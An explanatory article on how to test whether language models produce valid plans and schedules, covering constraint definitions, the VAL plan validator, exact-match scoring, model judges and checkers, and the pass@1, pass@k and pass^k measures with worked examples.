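# How to evaluate whether language models produce valid plans: first-attempt scores, error categories and what they show

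## What makes a plan valid?

Automated planning is the field of computer science that studies how machines can decide in advance what to do, in what order and with which resources. In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) trace it to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Scheduling, a closely related field in operations research, deals with questions such as which ship gets the quay and when. For decades the plans came from solvers, conventional programs that search for a valid or best plan. People now also give such problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write text from large amounts of existing text. The user describes a trip, a project or a day of meetings in ordinary words, and the model writes the plan.

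A plan can read well and still fail, for example because the taxi reaches the airport after the flight has left. A program can detect that kind of fault without judging style, which makes planning an attractive test of language models. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys such tests, from household robots to trip planning. A common score, pass@1, estimates how often a model's first attempt succeeds, so it depends heavily on what counts as success.

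An instance is one concrete planning problem, with particular tasks, durations and resources, such as a van. A plan is a full answer to an instance. It is either a sequence of actions or a schedule, which gives every task a start time and resources. A hard constraint is a rule that a plan must obey to be usable, while a soft constraint is only a preference. A valid plan breaks no hard constraint. Many papers call such a plan "feasible".

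The same type of rule can be a hard requirement in one planning problem and a preference in another. In *Elements of Scheduling*, Lenstra and Shmoys (2020) distinguish deadlines from due dates. A job that misses its deadline makes the schedule infeasible, while one that misses its due date may only make the schedule less desirable. Rules about order also vary. Builders have to finish the walls before they start the roof. But in the system described in *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which plans the order of configuration updates, putting one update before another can be just a preference, and a plan that ignores it is still safe but less desirable.

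### The constraints of a schedule

The standard model for scheduling with limited resources is the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. *Two Communities, One Problem* (Cohen, Kress and colleagues, 2026) defines it by tasks with fixed durations, the dependencies between them, and renewable resources with limited capacity. A renewable resource, such as a crane or a crew, is free again as soon as its task ends. Once a task starts, it must run without interruption until it finishes.

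Each task $i$ has a duration $p_i$, and a plan gives it a start time $s_i$. Every hard constraint is then a statement about these numbers that is either true or false. Jain and Wetter (2025) use the following kinds of constraint in *R-ConstraintBench*, a set of scheduling tests for language models.

Precedence comes first. If task $j$ depends on task $i$, then $j$ may not start until $i$ has finished:

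$$s_j \ge s_i + p_i$$

A plan that breaks this rule contains a precedence violation.

Resource capacity takes a little more notation. Let $q_{i,k}$ be the amount of resource $k$ that task $i$ uses, and $c_k(t)$ the amount that exists at time $t$. Then for every resource $k$ and at every moment $t$,

$$\sum_{i:\; s_i \le t < s_i + p_i} q_{i,k} \;\le\; c_k(t)$$

The sum runs over the tasks in progress at time $t$. A task counts as in progress when it starts but not when it ends, so if one job finishes with the crane at three o'clock, the next can start using it at three o'clock. A plan that exceeds the capacity double-books the resource. Capacity can be more than one unit. In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, the only resource has two units. Tasks *a* and *c* need one unit each and task *b* needs both, so *a* and *c* can run at the same time but *b* has to run alone. Capacity may also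 change over time, and Jain and Wetter model a maintenance period by setting $c_k(t) = 0$ while it lasts.

A task may also have a release time $r_i$, before which it cannot start, and a deadline $d_i$, by which it must end:

$$s_i \ge r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i + p_i \le d_i$$

Release times and deadlines are common in everyday requests. In one example that Li and colleagues reproduce, a visitor to San Francisco wants to meet James for at least 75 minutes, and James is at Alamo Square from 3:45 to 8:00 p.m. The meeting has a release time of 3:45 and a deadline of 8:00, so it must start by 6:45.

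The last kind concerns pairs of tasks that may not overlap, in whichever order they come:

$$s_i + p_i \le s_j \quad\text{or}\quad s_j + p_j \le s_i$$

Some pairs of tasks can't overlap, so either the first must finish before the second starts, or the second must finish before the first starts. Sanding one wall of a small room and painting another might be such a pair. A resource with a capacity of one imposes the same constraint on every pair of tasks that need it. These constraints are awkward to plan with because someone has to decide which task in each pair goes first, and an order that suits one pair can cause problems for another.

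### Four tasks, one van, one technician

A small instance shows the rules at work.

| Task | Duration | Needs | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours | van | none |
| B | 2 hours | van | starts after A ends |
| C | 4 hours | technician | none |
| D | 2 hours | technician | starts after B ends; must end by hour 7 |

There is one van and one technician, and the clock starts at hour 0. The plan must satisfy five hard constraints. Two are precedence constraints, $s_B \ge s_A + 3$ and $s_D \ge s_B + 2$. Two are resource constraints, because at most one task can use the van at any time and at most one can use the technician. The fifth is the deadline, $s_D + 2 \le 7$.

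Here are three plans for it.

| Plan | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 0–3 | 3–5 | 0–4 | 5–7 | obeys all five constraints |
| Plan P | 0–3 | 2–4 | 0–4 | 4–6 | B starts too early; van double-booked |
| Plan Q | 0–3 | 3–5 | 2–6 | 5–7 | technician double-booked |

In the valid plan, B starts at hour 3, when A ends and the van comes back. D starts at hour 5, when B ends. The technician finishes C at hour 4, waits an hour, and finishes D at hour 7, just inside the deadline.

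Plan P starts B at hour 2, an hour before A finishes. This breaks the rule that B follows A, and both tasks need the only van between hours 2 and 3. P meets the other constraints, since D waits for B, the technician is free by hour 4, and D ends an hour before the deadline. Plan Q gets every dependency right and meets the deadline, but C now runs until hour 6 and D starts at hour 5, so the technician has to work on two jobs at once for an hour. A single broken constraint makes a plan invalid, so both plans are invalid regardless of how many errors are counted in each.

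A, B and D must run one after another, take seven hours together, and finish by hour 7, so their start times are fixed and only C's can vary. If all tasks start on whole hours and end by hour 11, the time it would take to do the four one by one, there are 9 × 10 × 8 × 10 = 7,200 ways to fill in the four start times. Three of these are valid, with C starting at hour 0, 1 or 7.

If the deadline were hour 6, no valid plan would exist. A test might include such an instance by accident, and every model would then fail it, whatever start times the model wrote. To prevent this, Jain and Wetter run a solver on each instance and discard those that have no solution.

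### Valid is not the same as best

An optimal plan is the best valid plan by some stated measure. In scheduling, the usual measure is the makespan, the time at which the last task ends. In the example, starting C at hour 7 gives a valid plan with a makespan of 11 hours. Starting C at hour 0 or hour 1 gives a makespan of 7 hours, the shortest possible, because A, B and D alone take that long. A different measure can rank plans differently. Lenstra and Shmoys also discuss the sum of all completion times, which is 19 if C starts at hour 0 and 20 if it starts at hour 1, so only the first of these plans is still optimal.

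Plan P has a makespan of 6, shorter than any valid plan's, but only because it uses a van that is not there. Any comparison of plan quality therefore has to exclude invalid plans first, or it will favor plans that achieve a shorter makespan by violating the problem's constraints.

Many tests of language models require only a valid plan, not the best one. Jain and Wetter require only that the schedule obey every constraint, which in their view lets them attribute a failure to the handling of constraints rather than to a trade-off between goals. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, also accept any valid plan, a setting known as satisficing planning. They describe optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan, as fundamentally harder.

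### Plans as sequences of actions

The tests by Corrêa and colleagues use classical planning, the other main form of planning problem, which does not track clock time. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Each problem instance specifies the possible actions, an initial state and a goal.

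Aiello and Georgievski put this formally. An action $a$ has a set of preconditions $pre(a)$, an add list $add(a)$ and a delete list $del(a)$. It is applicable in state $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and the new state is then

$$s' = (s \cup add(a)) \setminus del(a)$$

A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state produced by the earlier ones and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

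In their example, a person without the key is locked inside a house, and the goal is to be outside with the key. The plan is *get keys, unlock, exit*. Getting the keys makes "owns the key" true. Unlocking requires a locked door and a key in hand. Both conditions now hold, so the person can unlock the door. Exiting makes "inside" false, which meets the goal. A plan can fail here in two ways. If it starts with *unlock*, it violates a precondition because the person has no key yet. If it stops after *unlock*, every step is legal, but it misses the goal because the person is still in the house.

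In this example, the lecture notes give *exit* a single precondition, that the person is inside. Under those rules, *get keys, exit* is also a valid plan, even though the person walks out through a locked door. A human reader would reject this plan, but validity depends only on the rules as written, so a plan that makes no sense can be valid if the rules are flawed.

Much of the van example would carry over to this form. Finishing A would make the fact "A is done" true, and B would have that fact as a precondition. Starting a job with the van would delete the fact "the van is free", and finishing the job would restore it. Breaking the required order and double-booking the van would then both be attempts to take an action whose preconditions do not hold. The durations and the deadline do not fit naturally, because classical planning does not represent time explicitly. Researchers usually write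 such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the kinds of objects and actions and another for the particular objects, initial state and goal.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Checking a schedule takes little computation. Each precedence constraint and each deadline needs one addition and one comparison. The capacity rule applies at every moment, but if capacity is constant, the checker only needs to add up the demand for each resource at each task's start time, because demand can rise only when a task starts. To check a classical plan, the checker simulates it by going through the actions in order, testing each action's preconditions and updating the state, and then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

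Finding a valid plan can be far harder than checking one. A yes-or-no question, such as "does this instance have a valid plan?", belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question is NP-complete if every other question in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore be a fast method for all of them. Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP problem. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November 2026 that the problem was still open and that most computer scientists believe no such method exists. They compare the difference between solving and checking to a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and seconds to check.

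Some very simple scheduling problems are NP-complete. Elffers and de Weerdt (2014), in *Scheduling with two non-unit job lengths is NP-complete*, ask whether a valid schedule exists for a list of jobs on a single machine, where each job has a release time and a deadline. There is a fast method for answering this if all jobs have the same length. The problem is NP-complete if the jobs have two different lengths, both whole numbers greater than one, such as two and three hours.

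Without deadlines, a valid schedule is easy to find because the tasks can run one at a time, in any order that respects the dependencies. No two tasks then compete for a resource, and if a resource is down, the plan can wait. If D had no deadline, for example, the four-task instance could be solved by starting A at 0, B at 3, C at 5 and D at 9. Finding the *shortest* schedule is still hard, and this is the sense in which Cohen and colleagues describe the project scheduling problem as NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem in NP. Deadlines can make it just as hard to find a valid plan, because asking whether a valid plan can end by hour 7 is the yes-or-no form of asking for the shortest plan. Other rules can have the same effect. According to *Solving the Resource Constrained Project Scheduling Problem with Generalized Precedences* (2010), it is already NP-hard to tell whether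 any valid schedule exists once the precedence rules may also set a maximum gap between two starts.

These hardness results concern the worst case, so NP-completeness alone does not explain why a language model fails on a particular instance. Elffers and de Weerdt note that conventional search methods work well on some kinds of randomly generated single-machine instances with up to 1,000 jobs. Cohen and colleagues found the shortest schedule for all 480 instances in their benchmark and proved it was the shortest. The van example also belongs to an NP-complete family, and a patient person can solve it by hand.

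Classical planning is harder still in the worst case. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, cite Tom Bylander's 1994 result that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains all of NP and, most researchers suspect, many other problems. One reason for the difficulty is that the shortest plan can have exponentially many steps, in which case even reading it takes too long. When a plan of polynomial length exists, a program can verify it in polynomial time, as with a schedule. The number of possible actions can still be very large. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million ways to load one container onto one truck in a problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

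## How is a plan checked, and what counts as a pass?

A planning test has four steps. The tester writes a prompt that states the problem and fixes the format of the answer. A parser extracts the plan from the model's reply. A checker then tests whether the plan meets each hard constraint, and a rule turns the results into a pass or a fail. A mistake at any step can cause a valid plan to fail or an invalid one to pass.

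Suppose a tester gives a model the instance with four tasks, one van and one technician. The prompt lists the tasks and rules and asks for the start times in JSON. A correct reply is `{"A": 0, "B": 3, "C": 0, "D": 5}`. The checker first confirms that the reply contains each task exactly once and no others. This step is easy to forget, but without it a reply that leaves out D would pass, because a missing task can't start too early or end too late. Next the checker evaluates the five constraints. Plan P starts B at hour 2, so the rule $s_B \ge s_A + 3$ becomes $2 \ge 3$, which is false, and the plan fails.

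The checker has to compute everything from the plan itself and ignore what the model writes about it. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) collected 1,000 everyday planning problems written in Bangla. One of them had no solution, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered it with a plan that cost 61,800 taka, one taka over the budget of 61,799, and gave the total as 60,300.

For classical planning, the prompt usually contains the two PDDL files. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) instructs the model to return only the plan, with one action per line. A program then checks that the actions can be parsed, that each action's preconditions are met, and that the final state satisfies the goal. A plan must meet all three conditions to pass.

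### How VAL executes a plan

Most researchers run the last two of those checks with a program called VAL, which *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes as the standard tool. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004).

VAL simulates the plan action by action, as described in the previous section. When the preconditions of action $a_i$ hold in the current state $S_i$, VAL removes the facts that the action deletes and then adds the new ones:

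$$S_{i+1} = (S_i \setminus del(a_i)) \cup add(a_i)$$

The formula quoted earlier from Aiello and Georgievski adds facts first and then deletes them. This gives the same result as VAL unless an action adds and deletes the same fact. That fact ends up true in VAL but false under the formula. A later action may need it, so the same plan could pass one checker and fail the other.

VAL also handles actions that take time. It splits each action into a start and an end, and between the two it checks any condition that must hold throughout. If the van example is encoded with the fact "the van is free", as sketched earlier, plan P fails at hour 2, when B needs a van that A is still using. Events at the same instant must not interfere, so one may not change a fact that the other depends on. In the plan that the previous section called valid, B starts at hour 3, exactly when the end of A frees the van.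 Under this encoding, VAL would require a small gap between A and B, although the capacity rule for schedules does not.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With more detailed output, it lists the actions that failed and the facts that would have to be true for them to work, such as a machine being switched on, but it does not suggest actions that would make those facts true. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) sorts VAL's error messages into three types: an unmet precondition, an unmet goal, and an action applied to an illegal object.

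VAL itself has had bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote a rival checker and proved with a theorem prover that it follows their definition of a valid plan. When they ran both on past competition problems, VAL crashed on 111 instances. They also found that VAL could treat `(P OA OB)` and `(P O AOB)` as the same fact, because they are identical without spaces, and used this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions. They reported the bugs, and none of these wrong verdicts had occurred on the competition problems, so the findings are weak grounds for doubting ordinary VAL results, though a surprising verdict is worth checking again.

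### One reference plan or any valid plan

Some benchmarks use exact match, which compares the answer with a stored reference plan instead of checking it against the constraints. This method is simple to program and doesn't require writing the rules in a form that a computer can test, but it is fair only if the reference plan is the only correct answer.

The best-known example is *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind benchmark of trips, meetings with friends and calendar appointments. The prompt includes five solved examples so that the model will copy their wording. For a trip, a text pattern extracts the day and the two cities of each flight, and the plan passes only if every item matches the reference.

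Zheng and colleagues say the trip problems contain enough constraints to leave only one solution, which is true of one problem they print. A traveler has 14 days for Helsinki (5 days), Barcelona (5) and Florence (6). Direct flights connect Barcelona with each of the other two cities, and a friend will be in Florence between days 9 and 14. Only the order Helsinki, Barcelona, Florence works. The stays add up to 16 days because each of the two flight days counts toward both cities, a convention a model has to pick up from the examples. When asked to look for errors in a plan for this trip, Gemini 1.5 Pro objected that it used day 5 both for Helsinki and for the flight to Barcelona.

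The benchmark's calendar problems are also supposed to have a single solution, but one of the printed examples has several. Harold is free all Monday, Patrick has five busy periods, and the task is to find half an hour that suits both between 9:00 and 17:00. The reference answer is 9:30, but five other start times on the hour or half hour also work (10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30). Exact match marks all five wrong, even though the prompt as printed doesn't specify the earliest time. A model might infer that rule from the solved examples.

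Trips have the same problem. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reports many itineraries that satisfied every constraint but scored zero, for instance because they visited the cities in a different but workable order. Using a language model to do the comparison doesn't solve this. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini decide whether each answer corresponded to the reference. Without any tools, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash scored 85.3% and 84.4% on meetings, but 5.3% and 98.4% on trips. A gap that large could come from the wording of the answers, the references or the judge as easily as from planning ability, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

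Evaluators usually check a plan by testing whether it meets the problem's constraints. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) uses exact comparison for logic problems but the plan validator VAL for plans, because a planning problem can have several valid answers. Constraint checking also works when a plan must be optimal to pass. In the calendar task of *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a program first checks that the proposal is feasible and then compares its cost with the lowest possible cost, so every plan that ties for best passes.

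### Why exact match is harder on strong models

Let $v$ be the share of a model's plans that are valid, and $m$ the share of those valid plans that match the reference. The exact-match score is $vm$. Among the failures, the share that are really valid plans is

$$\frac{v(1-m)}{1-vm}$$

Suppose 90% of a model's valid plans match the reference ($m = 0.9$). If only 10% of a weak model's plans are valid ($v = 0.1$), about 1% of the plans that fail the reference match are valid. For a strong model with $v = 0.95$, the figure is about 66%. Most of the weak model's plans break a rule, so they would fail whether they were checked against the rules or the reference. The strong model rarely breaks a rule, so most of its failures are valid plans that differ from the reference.

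BANGLAPLAN scores plans by exact match. Masud and colleagues hand-checked a sample of 50 from the 522 wrong plans produced by Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Forty-nine broke a hard constraint, for example by scheduling a visit before the office opened or by seating 3,300 exam candidates from a pool of 3,000. Several had copied the date from the format example in the prompt. The other plan met every constraint, and its only error was the order of two patients.

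On the solvable instances, GPT-6.1 Sol produced six wrong plans, two of which broke a hard constraint. One started an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test instead of the required 45, and the other brought a team back at 20:50 when the deadline was 20:30. A third plan was valid but cost 6,960 taka when 6,925 was possible. The other three matched the reference on the stated objective but failed a tie-break.

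Counting valid plans that differ from the reference as passes changes the scores only slightly. BANGLAPLAN has 744 solvable instances, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reference plan for 98.4% of them. Counting its four other valid plans would raise that to 98.9%. The same correction would take Qwen3.5-2B from 4.2% to roughly 5.5%, but that estimate is unreliable because it rests on one plan in the sample. The correction has a larger effect on GPT-6.1 Sol's failure count. The model missed 12 solvable instances, six by giving a plan that differed from the reference and six by answering that no plan existed. Four of those six plans were valid, so the correction would remove a third of its recorded failures.

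It would be wrong to call this a defect in BANGLAPLAN, because the prompts say which valid plan is wanted. Write $S_0$ for the set of all valid plans. The first objective keeps only the best plans in $S_0$, the second keeps the best of those, and so on:

$$S_k = \underset{y \in S_{k-1}}{\operatorname{arg\,opt}}\; f_k(y)$$

If several plans are still tied after the last objective, a tie-breaking rule picks one. The van instance, for example, has three valid plans. The first objective, the shortest makespan, leaves two of them, and the second, the smallest sum of completion times, leaves only the plan that starts C at hour 0.

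Exact match is sound under these conditions if the prompt states the objectives and tie-breaks and the scorer ignores differences such as spacing. Masud and colleagues also had a second person solve every problem without seeing the reference. But exact match is a stricter test, because the model must find the one plan that the instructions single out, and a plan that fails may still be usable.

### Language models as judges

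Some constraints are hard to write as a formula. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses household tasks such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, and a user may say that they worry about tools that produce high heat. Language models judge whether a plan respects such constraints and rate it for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. The pass rate depends heavily on whether these ratings count. GPT-5 could revise its plan over several rounds, and its final plan met all constraints on 89.6% of tasks, but it met them and also got high enough ratings on only 67.8%.

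Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024), in *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, measured how accurately eight language models judge whether a plan satisfies a constraint. They used 405 cases from meal plans, daily schedules and workouts, each pairing a plan with one numerical constraint and a human label for whether the plan satisfied it. GPT-4o was the most accurate, matching the label 97% of the time. The others matched it 68% to 91% of the time when given no worked examples. All the models except GPT-4o were less accurate on broken constraints than on satisfied ones. Madmoni and colleagues suspect that headings such as "Here is a 2000 calorie meal plan" caused this difference, but they did not test this.

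A judge that is right about 97% of individual constraints is not accurate enough to check whole plans, because a valid plan must satisfy every constraint. If a plan has ten constraints and the judge's errors are independent, all ten verdicts are right only about 74% of the time. A 3% error rate is also too high for grading strong planners. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 13 of BANGLAPLAN's 1,000 instances, and a judge that was wrong on 3% of them would make about 30 mistakes, more than the model did.

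Newer models do better on some formal problems. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether given plans were valid, using PlanBench, a collection of classical planning problems for language models. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. They also tried a method that looks more rigorous, in which the model translates the plan into a formal model and a conventional program checks it. The program is reliable, but it checks only the translation, which can contain errors. Accuracy fell to 95.9% for GPT-5 and 52.1% for GPT-4o. These figures exclude cases with no verdict (6.9% for GPT-5 and 34.6% for GPT-4o), which were often due to errors in the translation. Counting those cases as wrong lowers accuracy to about 89% and 34%.

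Results for less formal material are lower. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested how well four language models could find faults in household plans. The models found 68% to 80% of the faults, and 85% to 100% of their objections were correct. A simple rule-based program found 22% of the faults. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 yes-or-no checks on research reports and records of coding sessions. Although these are not plans, the task is similar because it also involves testing one stated requirement against a long text. Each score is the average of the accuracy on satisfied requirements and the accuracy on unsatisfied ones. The best model scored 94.7 on reports and 89.4 on coding, close to the human annotators' 94.5 and 90.5. A better judge may not help much where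 a requirement is vague enough for people to disagree about it.

### Checkers that models write

A model can also write a checking program once, and the program then judges the plans. This is attractive for planning because the program does the arithmetic the same way every time. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this approach works on 222 tasks involving software tools and code, again not planning tasks. Nineteen models wrote a checker for each task, and 4,993 hidden test cases showed whether the checkers accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones.

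Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. In the nine models whose false rejections were examined, most came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. One checker, written by GPT-6 Astra, rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup. GPT-6 Astra had never confirmed that any complete correct solution would pass.

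People also write faulty checkers. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checkers were faulty, and in 35 of those the checker had counted skipped tests as passes. Anyone who writes a plan checker should test it on several different valid plans as well as on broken ones, because a checker that rejects everything would judge every broken plan correctly.

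### Choices that move the score

Two testers with the same model, instances and checker can still report different scores, for example because they treat replies that the parser cannot read differently. BANGLAPLAN counts these replies as failures. Google's small open model Gemma 3 broke the required format on 70.3% of instances and scored 8.5% overall, but 28.6% of the replies that did parse were correct. The 8.5% figure is more useful to someone who wants to feed the output straight into other software. The 28.6% figure is a better measure of planning, although the instances where the model kept to the format may not be typical.

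Parsers also differ in how strict they are. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* ignores text around the answer and gives zero only if there is no answer to extract. *LexiCon* (2025), a test of planning with rules about time, goes further and replaces a misspelled action with the legal action that needs the fewest character changes. This corrects typing errors, but it can also turn an action that doesn't exist into a legal one that the model never chose.

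Replies cut off by a length limit are harder to spot. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* limits replies to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If a list of actions is cut off, the remaining lines may still parse, and the checker then reports an unmet goal, as it would for a bad plan. A JSON answer that is cut off lacks its closing bracket and is counted as a format error. Because cut-off replies can fall into different error categories, testers should record which replies reached the limit.

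Allowing another try after a format error raises the score too. With one retry, and the same odds as before, Gemma 3's score would rise from 8.5% to about 14.5%. With unlimited retries, it would approach 28.6%. Repeating the same prompt would not produce these gains in BANGLAPLAN's setup, because the model always picks the most likely next token and so tends to give the same reply. The tester would have to change the prompt or add randomness. Sending the model the checker's error message about a broken constraint changes the test more, because the score then measures repair as well as planning.

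The last choice concerns instances that have no valid plan. Jain and Wetter remove them, while BANGLAPLAN includes 256 on purpose and gives full credit for answering that no plan exists. The overall score is then a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = 0.744 \cdot \text{plans found} + 0.256 \cdot \text{unsolvable instances recognized}$$

A program that always answers "infeasible" scores 25.6%, and seven of the eleven model configurations scored lower. Qwen3.5-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, scored 30.9%. More than half of its correct answers were on unsolvable instances, and it found the right plan for only 19.5% of the solvable ones. After Masud and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on correct answers, it answered "infeasible" 91% of the time. Its score on 166 unseen instances rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, but the share of solvable instances for which it found the plan rose only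 from 3.2% to 4.0%.

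## What does pass@1 measure, and how precisely?

A language model can write a valid plan for an instance on one attempt and an invalid one on the next. It writes a reply token by token, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the pick more random by giving unlikely tokens a better chance.

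So for each instance $i$, a model with fixed settings has some probability $\rho_i$ of writing a plan that passes. Pass@1 is the average of these probabilities over the $M$ instances of a benchmark:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i$$

A tester can't observe $\rho_i$ directly but can estimate it by running the model on the same instance several times. If the model solves the van instance in three of ten attempts, the estimate is 0.3. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that most researchers who test agents (language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) run each task once and report the fraction that succeeded. That fraction is right on average, but it doesn't show which of the failed tasks the agent would have solved on another try.

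### Counting more than one attempt

The measures for repeated attempts come from code generation, where a program can also check the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early coding model Codex on 164 programming problems using pass@k, a measure they credit to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts passes its unit tests, the small programs that check the code's output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

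The second figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 attempts works. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to letting an oracle pick the best attempt, and they measured how much the oracle helped. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick from 100. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, a rough measure of the model's confidence, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on having the tests.

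A customer-service agent usually gets no second try, because it has already issued the refund or changed the flight. For this setting, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

### Estimating both measures from the same attempts

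Suppose a tester makes $n$ attempts at an instance and $c$ of them pass. To estimate the two measures for some $k$ no larger than $n$, imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ attempts at random, without putting any back. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws. A draw contains no success only if all $k$ attempts come from the $n-c$ failures, which happens in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

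$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A draw contains only successes if all $k$ attempts come from the $c$ that passed, so

$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the van instance, with $n = 10$, $c = 3$ and $k = 2$, the ten attempts form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 contain two failures, 3 contain two successes and 21 contain one of each. Pass@2 is $1 - 21/45 \approx 0.53$ and pass^2 is $3/45 \approx 0.07$. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average of these estimates over all instances.

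Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repeats of the whole test. Any $k$ different attempts are independent, so each draw contains only successes with probability $\rho^k$, and the average over draws has that same expected value. The same argument works for draws that contain only failures.

Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for $\rho$ in the formulas $1-(1-\rho)^k$ and $\rho^k$ gives biased estimates of pass@k and pass^k. In the example, the estimates are 0.51 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues show the bias for pass@k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows it for pass^k. The substitution amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can come up twice. A repeated attempt gives no new chance to succeed or fail, which makes the pass@k estimate too low and the pass^k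 estimate too high.

### Two models with the same pass@1

A steady model that always solves the same half of the instances and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an erratic model that solves every instance half the time. With five attempts at an instance, the erratic model succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^5$ and every time with probability $0.5^5$.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
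|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A test with one attempt per instance can't distinguish the two models, however many instances it has.

Real models fall between these extremes, and some are surprisingly far apart. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, which tests agents on office work such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each of the 507 tasks 20 times, and a program checked whether the agent had left the company's database in exactly the right state. These are not planning problems, but few tests of any kind repeat each task so often.

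| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved 20 of 20 times | Solved 1 to 19 times | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart on pass@1, but Claude Opus 5 solved almost twice as many tasks in all 20 attempts and also failed all 20 attempts on more than twice as many. GPT-6 Astra's consistency is close to Claude Opus 5's, and Kimi-K3's is closer to GPT-5.4's. Which of the four is best depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5 leads on pass@1 and pass^20, while Kimi-K3 leads on pass@20, with at least one success on 94% of the tasks.

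The counts in the table are more reliable than the pass^20 percentages printed beside them. Li and colleagues describe those percentages as plug-in estimates, which they used because the unbiased estimator is zero for any task with fewer than $k$ successes (here, $k = 20$). A task solved 19 times out of 20 therefore adds $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ to the total, even though the model failed it once. They report 30.6% for GPT-5.4, but it solved 128 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, which is 25.2%.

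Some of the variation also comes from outside the model. In Thinkingbox, another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time, and Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. A planning test with a fixed prompt has no simulated customer, so a model that is erratic on Thinkingbox may not be as erratic when it writes schedules.

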